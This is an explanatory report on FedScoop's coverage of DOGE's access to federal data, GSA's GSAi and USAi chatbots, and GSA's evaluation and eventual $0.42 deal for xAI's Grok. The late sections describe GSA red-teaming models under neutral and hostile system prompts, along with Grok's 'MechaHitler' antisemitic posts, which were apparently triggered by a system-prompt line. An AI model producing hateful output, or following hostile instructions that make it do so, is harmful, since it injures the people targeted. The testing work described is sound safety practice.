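# FedScoop's reporting on DOGE, the GSAi chatbot and generative AI in US federal agencies

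## FedScoop, DOGE and access to government data

FedScoop is an American news website that covers how the federal government buys and uses technology. In 2025 its reporters followed two overlapping stories. Agencies were adopting generative AI, software that writes text or code on request. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created by President Donald Trump and at first led by the billionaire Elon Musk, was cutting staff and contracts and gaining access to government databases.

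Scoop News Group owns FedScoop, along with sister titles on defense, cybersecurity, AI, state government and education. FedScoop (2015) described itself in a press release as a "tech media and events company." The group's events, such as FedTalks and CyberWeek, bring together the officials who run government technology and the people who sell it to them, and its readers are roughly the same people. In a company profile on Motherbase, the group counts "the biggest tech companies in the world" among its clients and sponsors, and on its own website it invites advertisers to promote their brands on its news sites. Sponsors can also pay for articles. According to the label EdScoop prints on these articles, the group's content studio produces them in consultation with the sponsor and separately from the newsroom.

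FedScoop reports on an industry that also buys its advertising and sponsors its events, as is common for a trade publication. Many of the stories that matter here rest on documents a reader can check, such as audit reports, letters from members of Congress, and messages an agency had to release under freedom of information law. These commercial ties still matter when a story depends on a supplier's own account of its product.

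In July 2025 FedScoop's *Grok for gov?* reported that staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs much of the government's buying and shared technology, appeared to be preparing to test Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The article credits the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism with support. Tarbell is a nonprofit that places early-career reporters in newsrooms and gives grants, typically of $1,000 to $15,000, for reporting on AI. In its profile on the nonprofit directory Idealist, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, it promises that the journalists it supports follow "their own investigations, not our preferences." Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* names its main funder as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. Critics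 object that donors are influencing coverage of an issue they care about, a complaint summed up in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The complaint has little force against the Grok story, because the main evidence was a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub that anyone could read until it disappeared after publication.

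### DOGE and the rules around it

Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, with the stated mission of modernizing federal technology. The name covers several bodies, which makes it harder to work out who did what. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists them in *DOGE* (2026): a U.S. DOGE Service inside the Executive Office of the President, a temporary organization inside that Service, and a DOGE team in each agency. The order directed agency heads to give the Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. In February 2025, three further orders gave the agency teams a role in staffing, deregulation, and contracts and grants.

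DOGE appears to have stopped operating as a central body by November 2025, but part of it survives. That month Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, answered a question about DOGE's status by saying "That doesn't exist," according to Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025). Within weeks, two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that the work was still going on. The temporary organization formally ended on July 4, 2026, the date set in the original order. But the order did not abolish the wider DOGE Service, and GAO pointed out in August 2026 that the Service's staff could continue some of the same initiatives. An official at the Service had told FedScoop in April that it was hiring.

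FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, comes up often in arguments over DOGE and AI. It checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. This matters for chatbots because most run on a supplier's servers, so anything an employee types or uploads leaves the agency's own machines. FedRAMP approval does not cover the quality of a chatbot's answers.

The other is the AI use case inventory, the public list of current and planned AI uses that agencies must keep under the Advancing American AI Act.

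People in this dispute often conflate three claims: that DOGE staff could access sensitive data, that they put the data into AI tools, and that the tools' output determined what or whom to cut. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

### Who could see the data

There is no serious doubt that DOGE staff had access to government data, since the executive order demanded it. The open question has been whether they and the agencies followed the security rules, and the most precise answer comes from the Treasury.

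GAO examined what two DOGE staffers did between January 20 and April 11, 2025, at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury that pays out tax refunds, benefits and federal salaries. One of them could view, copy and print data from three payment systems. The bureau also mistakenly gave that person temporary power to create, change and delete records in one of them. GAO found no sign that anyone had altered anything. It did find that a DOGE staffer had sent a spreadsheet out of the Treasury without encrypting it or getting the bureau's approval, as FedScoop's *DOGE duo ducked security rules during Treasury stint, GAO finds* recounted in April 2026. The spreadsheet held personal information on 350 people listed for payments from the foreign aid agency USAID, and two DOGE members at GSA received a copy.

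Bureau officials told the auditors that they rated the disclosure "low risk" because the file contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. They said their privacy office had discussed it, but the Treasury could not produce a document showing that the office agreed. The bureau had put in place only five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked. One DOGE staffer left the job without being told about, or agreeing to, the rules on protecting data after departure. The Treasury episode concerned data access and handling and did not involve AI.

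The claims about the Social Security Administration are much larger in scale but less well supported. In September 2025, the Democratic staff of the Senate's homeland security committee published a report based on visits to three agencies and disclosures from whistleblowers, including Chuck Borges, Social Security's former chief data officer. According to the whistleblowers, DOGE employees copied the agency's master file of Social Security numbers, which covers every American who has one, into a cloud environment. They worked on it there without verified security controls, and the agency could not see what they were doing. Even Borges did not have that level of access. The staff also quoted an internal risk assessment that estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance of a breach with "catastrophic adverse effect."

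The report comes from one party and relies heavily on people who had fallen out with the agency's leadership. During the visits, agency officials directly contradicted the whistleblowers about DOGE's security practices. The risk assessment is the strongest evidence because it came from inside the agency, and the people who wrote it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it is an estimate of what might happen, and the staff did not establish that anyone had stolen or leaked the file. The report's five findings deal with privacy, secrecy, the chain of command and the special treatment of DOGE personnel, and none concerns AI.

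A wider audit might have shown how typical these cases were, but after spending 18 months on six agencies, GAO reported on September 29, 2026 that it could not tell whether systems and data had been protected. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), this was because the Department of Education, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration provided incomplete information, while the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage at all. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the same day, in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

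The lack of answers is not proof of wrongdoing. GAO did get an answer at the National Labor Relations Board. Its *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) found that DOGE staff on loan to the board did not access its systems between mid-April and late July 2025. So DOGE staff did not always access the databases of the agencies where they were placed.

### Who put data into AI tools

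The best-known claim about AI comes from the Washington Post, which reported on February 6, 2025 that DOGE was feeding sensitive Department of Education data into AI software to find things to cut. The data included internal financial records and personal details of people who manage grants.

A month later, Gerry Connolly of Virginia, then the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, wrote to the heads of Commerce, Homeland Security, Education, Energy and other departments to warn that using AI tools without proper approval could break the law. The laws at issue, according to FedScoop's *Top Oversight Democrat warns of DOGE AI use in federal agencies*, are the Privacy Act, the E-Government Act and the Federal Information Security Management Act. Connolly asked each department to list, by March 26, the AI that staff had used since January, the data entered into it and the people who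 had handled that data.

In the letters, Connolly also cited an analysis by a publication, the Cyber-Intelligence Brief, that linked government internet addresses to Inventry.ai, an AI product for managing supply chains. The publication's analysts saw signs of a "massive firehose of data" going to the company's servers and thought DOGE had probably sent Education Department data there. Inventry.ai had no FedRAMP approval, which MeriTalk, another government technology site, also reported.

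If true, this would be a very clear breach of the rules. But the evidence is an internet address, which can link a government network to a company's servers but doesn't show what traveled between them or who sent it. The analysts inferred that the traffic was Education data sent by DOGE, and they hedged that inference with "likely." Connolly was similarly careful about a second worry, that Musk might be using government data to improve Grok. He raised it in the letters only as a possibility and gave no example.

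In April 2025, 48 House Democrats took up the complaint in a joint letter to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies use AI. Nextgov's *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use* (2025) named Don Beyer, Mike Levin and Melanie Stansbury as the leaders of the effort. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Don Beyer (2025), cites the same three statutes, though it cites the 2014 version of the information security law. Together these laws limit what personal data agencies may share, require them to collect and disclose as little as they can, and require a written assessment of the privacy risks before an agency builds or buys a system that handles such data. The signers added that Vought's own AI memos, issued two weeks earlier, still warned against letting companies train commercial models on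 nonpublic government data.

They then asked eleven questions, apparently without knowing the answers. Among other things, they asked whether DOGE had used models from xAI and whether anyone had used government data to train Grok. They also asked whether Grok, or the models behind GSAi (the chatbot that GSA had opened to its own staff in March, with a push from DOGE), had gone through a federal procurement process, and whether AI had made or recommended a decision on someone's job, or on a contract or grant.

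The letter's factual claims come from the press. For the Education data, the signers cite the same Washington Post article that Connolly had used. For another item, they cite TechCrunch, which had found that a DOGE staffer who also worked at SpaceX had built an AI assistant for colleagues on top of Grok-2 and hosted it on a personal website. That finding shows that an unofficial tool existed, but not whether anyone gave it government records. The accounts of the Education story in FedScoop, MeriTalk, Nextgov and two sets of congressional letters mostly repeat the Post's reporting, plus one network analysis, so they don't amount to five independent confirmations. The Post's account may well be right. GAO was best placed to check DOGE's conduct at the Education Department, but the department gave it incomplete information.

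The sharpest conflict between a report and an official reply concerned the Department of Homeland Security. In May 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DOGE staff had told department officials to use Grok even though the department had not approved it. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular tool. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because the denial covers only pressure and would still be true if DOGE staff had merely recommended Grok or used it themselves. Reuters could not determine what data, if any, had been entered into Grok. Without logs or a named witness, the dispute remains unresolved.

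### Whether AI made the decisions

For dismissed employees and scientists who have lost grants, the most important claim is that AI made the decision. The usual example for staff is the February 2025 email that told federal workers to list what they had done the previous week. The House letter repeats a report that DOGE's team at OPM ran the replies through an AI system. That would not show that AI decided whom to fire, and the signers evidently did not think they had established this, since they asked Vought whether AI had made or recommended any employment decision.

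The letter has one example in which AI seems to have led to action, and it isn't about DOGE. The signers wrote that officials had used CamoGPT, an Army chatbot, in a purge of federal materials that removed references to the Navajo Code Talkers and the Tuskegee Airmen. They made this connection themselves from two articles, one about the Army running CamoGPT over its training materials and another about the Pentagon restoring the deleted histories.

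ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported a stronger case in June 2025. It obtained the code of a tool that a DOGE engineer had written at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which used an AI model to identify contracts the department could do without. The model was given only the opening portion of each contract and sometimes got the value wildly wrong. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had since canceled at least two dozen of them. The department said its own employees had reviewed contracts before canceling any. With a list that long, some overlap would occur even if nobody had read it, so the matches alone do not show how much weight the reviewers gave to the tool's output. Veterans Affairs is also one of the two agencies that did not engage with GAO's audit.

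DOGE also chose targets in other ways. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (October 2026) describes messages from April and May 2025 that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained under freedom of information law. The messages center on Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate at the agency, who recommended ending grants from programs that Congress had required it to run and worked from a list that the Florida governor's office had supplied. On May 19, Terrell wrote that "WH" (the White House) "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants" to terminate.

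The message appears to conflict with what Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026, which was that the White House was not involved in deciding which proposals the agency funds. A White House spokesperson replied that Kratsios had been speaking only for the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The spokesperson also defended DOGE's part, saying that it had given agencies guidance in line with Trump's order against diversity programs. The science agency declined to comment. According to a government court filing, Terrell belonged to the health department's DOGE team and was not directly an employee of the DOGE Service.

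These messages are good evidence that DOGE drove decisions, better than anything available for most agencies. They also suggest that people rather than AI made those decisions, since they describe one political office sending another a list. Somebody may have used a chatbot or a keyword search to draw up the lists, but the messages give no reason to think so. They show why it is a mistake to assume that a crude or hasty cut must have been the work of software.

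### What the AI inventory can reveal

Agencies have to publish their AI uses, and the inventory has become fuller. OMB's governmentwide tally for 2025 came to about 3,600 uses, up again from the year before, as FedScoop noted. The entries show which agencies report using AI, what they use it for, and whether each system is a pilot or in regular use. Agencies also have to mark "high-impact" uses, a category that under Vought's memos includes employment decisions about federal workers. An official AI system for choosing whom to dismiss should therefore appear in the inventory, marked as high-impact.

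The total is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses, because a chatbot open to an entire department and an experiment with a handful of users can each count as one entry. Some of the growth may come from better reporting. Intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting, and the Defense Department does not have to list its uses individually.

The larger difficulty for the disputes over DOGE is that agencies fill in the inventory themselves, once a year, and describe systems rather than individual uses. An entry does not record which files an employee uploaded on a given day or whether a manager followed the output. Connolly was worried about unapproved uses. If a staffer had pasted a grants spreadsheet into an outside chatbot in February 2025, that use could have appeared in the inventory only if the staffer had told the agency about it.

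## GSAi and USAi, the government's own chatbots

Roughly speaking, GSA built GSAi so that its staff wouldn't paste spreadsheets into outside chatbots. In its March 2025 launch statement, GSA said it built the tool in response to staff feedback and out of concern that commercial AI tools might not meet the government's security and privacy requirements.

The magazine Wired reported on the chatbot before GSA announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Wired reported in February 2025 that GSA was developing a chatbot after deciding that Google's Gemini didn't meet its needs, and that DOGE planned to use the chatbot to analyze contracts. *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) relays the main findings of Wired's follow-up in early March, which were that about 150 GSA employees had tried the tool in a February pilot, about 1,500 workers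 now had it, and DOGE had greatly sped up a project that was already months old.

Some outlets gave DOGE more credit than that. Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot* calls GSAi "a custom chatbot from Elon Musk's DOGE." FedScoop credited Wired with the discovery and cited its own source, a GSA official familiar with the project, who said that staff from GSA's IT office and its technology consulting arm, Technology Transformation Services, had helped build the tool. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* also traces the platform to the agency's own early prototypes. The claim that DOGE hurried the release rests on Wired's unnamed sources, and GSA did not mention DOGE in its launch statement. The claim is still plausible because Thomas Shedd, the former Tesla engineer who ran Technology Transformation Services, was pushing for government-wide AI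 tools.

### How GSAi worked

FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* gives the fullest early account of the design. Employees typed requests into a single chat window and could at first choose between two versions of Anthropic's Claude and one of Meta's Llama. GSA expected to add more models because it did not want to depend on one vendor.

The official said the models were not connected to GSA's internal knowledge bases. GSAi could therefore rewrite a paragraph that an employee supplied but could not look up an agency policy or an old contract. The official also said that safety controls were supposed to stop people from sharing personal and sensitive information. An internal memo that Wired obtained barred staff from entering any nonpublic information, including work products and emails. GSA also told FedScoop that employees were not meant to use the tool for official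 decisions, but nothing in the official's description suggests that the software could enforce this rule.

These limits reduced the risk but also restricted what the chatbot could do. One employee told Wired that it was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers."

GSA seems to have relaxed the limits within months. In July 2025 Stephen Ehikian, the agency's acting head, said contracting officers were using GSAi to review contracts, according to FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*. This seems to conflict with the March memo, unless the contracts were public or GSA had changed the rule. By September, *AI strategies and compliance plan*, by GSA's chief AI officer, Whitman (2025), listed summarizing meeting notes and searching for policy guidance among the chatbot's uses.

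GSA logged employees' prompts but did not treat their conversations with the chatbot as federal records, which agencies must preserve and can destroy only on an approved schedule. Without that protection, the conversations may no longer exist when someone later asks how an agency reached a decision.

The National Archives, which oversees federal recordkeeping, partly backed GSA's position in August 2026. It told agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether material is a record depends on what people do with it. A saved prompt is probably a record if an employee circulates it or uses it for official purposes, and so is a saved answer that the agency uses in its business. Will (2026) explained in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that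 notes and unused results an employee keeps for "personal convenience" are exempt.

By that standard, GSA could leave out an employee's abandoned draft, but it could not safely exclude every conversation. If staff obeyed the ban on using the chatbot for official decisions, few conversations would have qualified as records. A contracting officer's review of a contract is much harder to classify. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to record their interactions with AI.

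### Fears of replacement and surveillance

GSA introduced GSAi while it was cutting staff. NPR reported that the agency had dismissed more than 1,000 employees in February. It had also closed 18F, a team that helped other agencies build technology and buy software. FedScoop reported that workers were anxious that DOGE would use AI to replace or watch them. The GSA official replied that the agency was judging the tool by adoption, not by hours or workers saved.

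The timing supports what the official said about replacing workers, at least for the spring of 2025. The February dismissals came before most employees had the chatbot, and a tool without access to the agency's files could not have taken over many jobs. But by June 2026, GSA's leaders had moved from measuring adoption to advertising hours saved. In July 2025, Ehikian had said that the agency's automation was "not about eliminating workers," but he also described a coming phase in which a "more slimmed down version of GSA" would reorganize its work and bring in new technology.

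The official's reply was a weak answer to the fear of surveillance, because an agency can only measure adoption by recording use. The successor platform, USAi, collects users' names, prompts, uploaded documents and clicks, along with the answers they receive, according to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*. Administrators at each agency can read their own users' logs until the system deletes them after a limited time. The companies that supply the models cannot see the conversations.

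A manager with that access could learn a lot about how an employee works, so the fear that managers could use the logs against employees is reasonable. The reporting on GSAi and USAi contains no case of this.

### How many people used it

In the same July appearance, Ehikian said that 50 percent of GSA employees, on average, used GSAi "every single day." FedScoop noted that it was unclear how GSA had arrived at the figure.

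GSA's own evaluators had much better data because they analyzed the chatbot's logs from March 21 to April 25, 2025, its first five weeks of general release. In that time, 3,959 of an estimated 11,452 employees used it. GSA calls GSAi "GSA chat" in the published evaluation. The table converts the evaluators' and Ehikian's percentages into numbers of people.

| Use of GSAi | Share of staff | Approximate number of people |
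|---|---|---|
| At least once in the first five weeks | 35% | 3,959 (exact count) |
| Tried it, but used it less than weekly | 24% | 2,750 |
| Weekly | 9% | 1,030 |
| At least daily | 2% | 230 |
| Daily, according to Ehikian in July | 50% | 5,730 |

Ehikian's figure implies about 25 times as many daily users as the evaluators found. It also exceeds the total number of people who had tried the chatbot by late April.

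Growth could explain some of the gap, since Ehikian spoke almost three months after the logs ended. But to explain all of it, daily use would have had to double about every two and a half weeks throughout that period. This seems unlikely for a tool whose median user sent six prompts in five weeks.

Ehikian was more likely quoting a different statistic. He may have meant that half the staff had used GSAi at least once by July, which is easy to believe because it would have required only about 1,800 new users. He may also have been counting other AI tools, since some employees used Gemini or ChatGPT. A different headcount would not support the claim. The evaluators left out 1,661 people who had accepted an offer to resign, and including them would lower the share of users. For 230 daily users to make up half the workforce, GSA would have had to shrink to about 460 people.

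Neither Ehikian nor the evaluators gave a daily user count for July, which would settle the question. FedScoop attributed the claim to Ehikian in its headline and included the caution in the text. It left out the caution when it repeated the figure later that month.

The evaluators also surveyed staff in May and early June and interviewed six of them. Users most often named saving time as a benefit, and they mainly used the chatbot to draft or edit text, summarize and do research. The most common complaint, chosen by 52 percent, was that GSAi was not part of the software they already worked in. A third said inaccurate answers kept them from using it more, and the same share blamed poor quality.

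Only 281 people answered the survey, including roughly one in six daily users but only about one in a hundred nonusers. As a result, daily users made up 14 percent of respondents but 2 percent of staff, while people who had never used the chatbot made up 26 percent of respondents but about 65 percent of staff. The results help show what bothered people who used GSAi, but they cannot show what the typical GSA employee thought of it.

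Of the 72 nonusers who did reply, 39 used other AI tools instead. The other 33 avoided generative AI altogether, and the obstacle they chose most often was that they did not think it useful for their work. So neither GSAi use nor overall AI use is a reliable guide to the other.

In the logs, 82 percent of the staff who used the chatbot never switched from the default model, which also casts doubt on how much the choice of models mattered to them. Engadget identified the default in early March as Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model than Claude Sonnet, which was also available. If GSA kept that default, some of the complaints about quality may have been about the smaller model.

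In June 2026 Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said that about 70 percent of the agency's workforce regularly used AI, up from around 15 percent when Trump returned to office. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* does not define regular use. The closest figure in the 2025 evaluation is the 11 percent of staff who used GSAi at least weekly. That figure and Lynch's 70 percent do not measure the same thing, though a rise from 11 to 70 percent in 14 months is possible, especially if Lynch was counting every AI tool.

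Lynch also linked this use to about 400,000 hours saved through automation, without explaining the calculation. A year earlier, Ehikian had claimed more than 300,000 hours for the first half of 2025 alone. Ehikian's example was robotic process automation, which repeats a fixed series of clicks and entries and does not need a chatbot. If Lynch's total included those hours, they would make up about three quarters of it. Lynch counted another 500,000 hours from employees pointing out tasks that GSA could drop or simplify, which need not involve AI.

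Whitman, the chief AI officer, had been more cautious than Lynch the month before, and closer to the evidence. MeriTalk reported Whitman as saying of the return on giving everyone a chatbot that "fundamentally, we don't know."

### From one agency to the whole government

When GSA launched GSAi, it said it wanted to share the tool with other agencies. In June 2025, 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump’s Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* gave the first details, based on code that GSA's programmers had posted publicly for a site called AI.gov. The site was due to launch on July 4 with a chatbot, an analytics feature showing how much a team used AI, and an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. GSA's page soon came down, according to TechRadar's *Trump administration AI plans apparently leaked on GitHub*.

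AI.gov did not launch on July 4 as planned. FedScoop then found that GSA had registered a different address, usai.gov. The product that opened there in August had the same three parts as AI.gov, so it was very probably the same project under a new name.

Whitman explained the plan in July, as reported in FedScoop's *GSA is planning to bring its chatbot to the rest of government*. Each agency would get its own isolated copy, while GSA maintained the infrastructure and analytics. Whitman said agencies were all "building the exact same thing" and could save money by sharing. An AI official elsewhere in government told FedScoop that the council of chief AI officers had recently discussed the idea, and that protecting each agency's data was a potential concern.

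The privacy policy partly addresses that concern, since GSA says in it that it does not own or manage other agencies' conversation data. But GSA does learn from how people use the platform. According to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like ‘code development’ between agencies*, GSA chief information officer David Shive said in late 2025 that the agency asked users to rate answers and used the ratings to rank the companies' models. The ranking's quality depends on those ratings, and in GSA's own 2025 evaluation only 16 percent of users had given any feedback on answers.

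In a July 22 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025), members of Congress asked whether AI.gov would replace federal employees, how GSA would protect personal data, and whether GSA would pay by use or by the number of users. They also asked whether any vendor had offered a free trial, and how GSA would avoid becoming dependent on the product afterward.

USAi opened in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It did not include Grok, and GSA said it tested models for safety before adding them. Before the launch, two senior GSA officials described the platform to FedScoop for *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. But a person familiar with the matter told the same reporters that GSA had not briefed agencies' chief AI officers as of late afternoon the day before the launch.

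That claim comes from one unnamed person. The officers' council had discussed the idea weeks earlier, so it wasn't entirely new to them. The practical harm was probably small, because an agency had to sign an agreement with GSA and have its own environment set up before its staff could start. Still, it was an odd way to introduce a service that depended on those officers' cooperation.

GSA's figures for how many agencies joined USAi do not rise steadily. A spokesperson told FedScoop in late 2025 that GSA was working with more than 15 agencies to deploy it. In December, Whitman told FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) that it had rolled out to more than 20. But Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported that GSA's April 2026 budget request counted 15 agencies using it, with others on a waiting list. Lynch's figure in June was over 25. The April figure may be lower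 because some agencies had signed up without using the platform, or because GSA drafted the request months before publishing it.

Reports of Lynch's June speech differ on how many more agencies were due to join during the rest of the year. Nextgov/FCW quoted Lynch as saying "another 16", while MeriTalk (2026) reported 60. The smaller number fits the pace so far much better. Like entries in the AI inventory, a count of agencies does not show how many people use the platform.

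The choice of models also widened. By April 2026, Nextgov/FCW's list included models from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. GSA temporarily removed Anthropic's models from the platform.

### From free trial to fee

GSA said in its launch statement that USAi was available to agencies "at no cost to them." It planned a six-month trial, but the free period lasted about a year. In the April 2026 budget request, GSA said it would begin charging in fiscal year 2027, which started in October 2026. Until then, the platform drew on the Federal Citizen Services Fund, which combines money from Congress with payments from other agencies. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that fees would let USAi grow without relying solely on that funding.

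*USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported on September 2 that GSA's website now listed the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs." Agencies would pay GSA for running the service and also cover the model companies' usage charges. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about the amount.

GSA may not have had an answer. It wrote on its *Partnerships* page for USAi that the free trial had ended and that rates were "currently being established." By late November, its *Buy SI* page (GSA had begun replacing "AI" with "super intelligence") still had the September wording and no figure. FedScoop was right that the free offer was over, but agencies could not tell from GSA's public pages what they would owe.

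Charging for use makes sense because people's use of chatbots varies widely. At GSA in the spring of 2025, licensing every employee would have meant paying for about 7,500 people who never opened the tool. Whitman told FedTech that there is a "crossover point" at which heavy use makes an unlimited license cheaper than paying by the token, the small unit of text companies use to measure use of their models. USAi's management console lets an agency see which option would be cheaper before it signs a contract. Paying by use is also risky because software connected through the API can send requests around the clock, and Whitman warned MeriTalk that such costs "can get out of hand real quick."

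The best available account of what else the fee buys is a sales pitch by Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI. At a webinar in October 2026, he said that USAi spares agencies months of purchasing and security approval. GSA does "most of the boring work," he said, so that a team can "rapidly turn the key" and start. Palmer did not directly address the new price, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). His argument is strongest for small agencies, one of which told GSA that it could not have had such tools without USAi. A large department with its own cloud contracts and security staff has less to gain.

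GSA has collected evidence that would help agencies decide. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026) quotes Whitman as saying in February 2026 that "we owe the public some transparency" about whether USAi was succeeding. Whitman also said GSA planned to release documentation on how the government uses AI.

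## How GSA tested AI models, and the case of Grok

GSA also holds the results of the tests it runs before adding a model to USAi, which agencies could use when choosing a model. Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from interviews that officials gave to FedScoop. Grok was awkward to test because Musk, who had led DOGE, owned its maker, and because it had just produced a run of antisemitic public posts.

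### The tests

A senior GSA official told FedScoop in August 2025 that each model went through three evaluations before agencies could try it on USAi. A safety evaluation checked for problems such as hate speech, and a performance evaluation measured how well the model answered questions. In the third, red-teaming, testers deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. A safety team then reviewed the results.

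GSA approves models by "family" instead of one version at a time, as Whitman explained that month in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Staff would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together, then ask the agency's "safety board" whether the family met its standards. This saves work when companies release new versions every few months, but two models with the same name can behave quite differently, so approval of one may cover another that nobody has tested closely. FedScoop's articles don't give a passing score or explain what happens to a model that answers questions well but does badly on safety.

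Whitman said GSA would test Grok under three conditions that differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company or agency gives a model before the user types anything. GSA would first run Grok without a system prompt, to see how it behaved "in a neutral fashion," then with one, and finally with a "negative" one, meaning hostile instructions.

These conditions mattered because of an incident in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler," apparently because someone had added a line to its system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. The line was later removed, and xAI apologized and blamed an update to its code. If that line was the only cause, Grok might look fine with no system prompt and fail only with a hostile one, and an agency could avoid most of the trouble by writing sensible instructions. If Grok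 made such remarks with no instructions at all, the problem would be in the model itself, and deleting a line would not fix it. The hostile test means little without a comparison with other models, though, since bad enough instructions can make many models behave badly.

FedScoop also found public code that it inferred was connected to Whitman's program. A GSA-affiliated user on GitHub was building a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF, and the project's files mentioned GSAi. One guide in the project discussed testing models for toxicity and misinformation, and a related paper described a trial with a large US government department. GSA did not say whether it used any other red-teaming platform, was checking GSAi's capacity to spread misinformation, or was looking at DeepSeek, a Chinese system that many agencies have banned.

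### From a GitHub page to a 42-cent deal

FedScoop's original Grok story, in July 2025, was based on a GitHub page for a project called "10x-ai-sandbox." In a section titled "Introduce Grok 3," one person was trying and failing to get access to the model. FedScoop matched several names on the page to people affiliated with GSA. This is good evidence that GSA staff wanted to test Grok, and it suggests they had not got far.

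FedScoop's other claim, that Grok had recently been approved for GSAi, was bigger but rested on weaker evidence, the accounts of two unnamed people. Later that month, Whitman told reporters that GSA was still evaluating Grok and was "not trying to put it into operation," FedScoop reported. The sources may have been wrong, or GSA may have pulled back after the antisemitic posts, which appeared the same week as the first article.

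On July 14, four days after that article, xAI announced a product line called Grok for Government. The company said it had joined GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (Axios, 2025), which also reports a Defense Department contract, quotes xAI as saying that every federal department, agency or office could now get its products. By xAI's account, agencies could already buy a model that GSA was still testing. A place on the schedule does not show that GSA's safety team has passed a product.

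Two Democrats on the House oversight committee, Robert Garcia of California and Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, wrote to GSA before the end of the month. FedScoop obtained the letter and described it in *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*. The lawmakers asked for GSA's communications with xAI and the Defense Department, and for the full history of changes to the missing GitHub page. They also asked for the names and financial disclosures of everyone at GSA who was evaluating xAI's models, presumably to look for ties to Musk. They suspected that agencies might adopt Grok without the required security and privacy checks. FedScoop cautioned that AI tools do not automatically have to go through FedRAMP.

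In August, GSA announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic and opened USAi without Grok. FedScoop then checked the website of Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to governments, for xAI's federal offer. *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that an archived copy of Carahsoft's xAI page included federal sales through GSA, while the current page listed only an offer for state and local governments. FedScoop also found an xAI service agreement on the site marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25," and a source confirmed that GSA staff had met xAI representatives on June 4.

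Wired reported a likely explanation the same week. Its sources said xAI had been due to get a deal like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and two of them believed GSA had dropped it because of Grok's antisemitic remarks. The dates on FedScoop's documents fit this account, since the meeting and the approved agreement both came before the July posts. The documents show that GSA and xAI had made considerable progress toward a deal by then, but not why the listing disappeared.

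GSA told FedScoop that it was "engaging all companies equally" and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination." The second statement turned out to be true, but the first is hard to reconcile with an email that Wired published soon afterward. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's buying arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, told staff in the email, "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH." Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* relays the message. The words "go back" also support FedScoop's inference from the Carahsoft page that Grok had been on the schedule and come off it.

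In September 2025, GSA announced that any agency could get Grok 4 and a cheaper version, Grok 4 Fast, for $0.42 in total. The offer was to last 18 months, until March 2027, longer than any earlier AI deal in the OneGov program. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies set up the models. Agencies that wanted more features, or a subscription aligned with FedRAMP's requirements, would have to upgrade.

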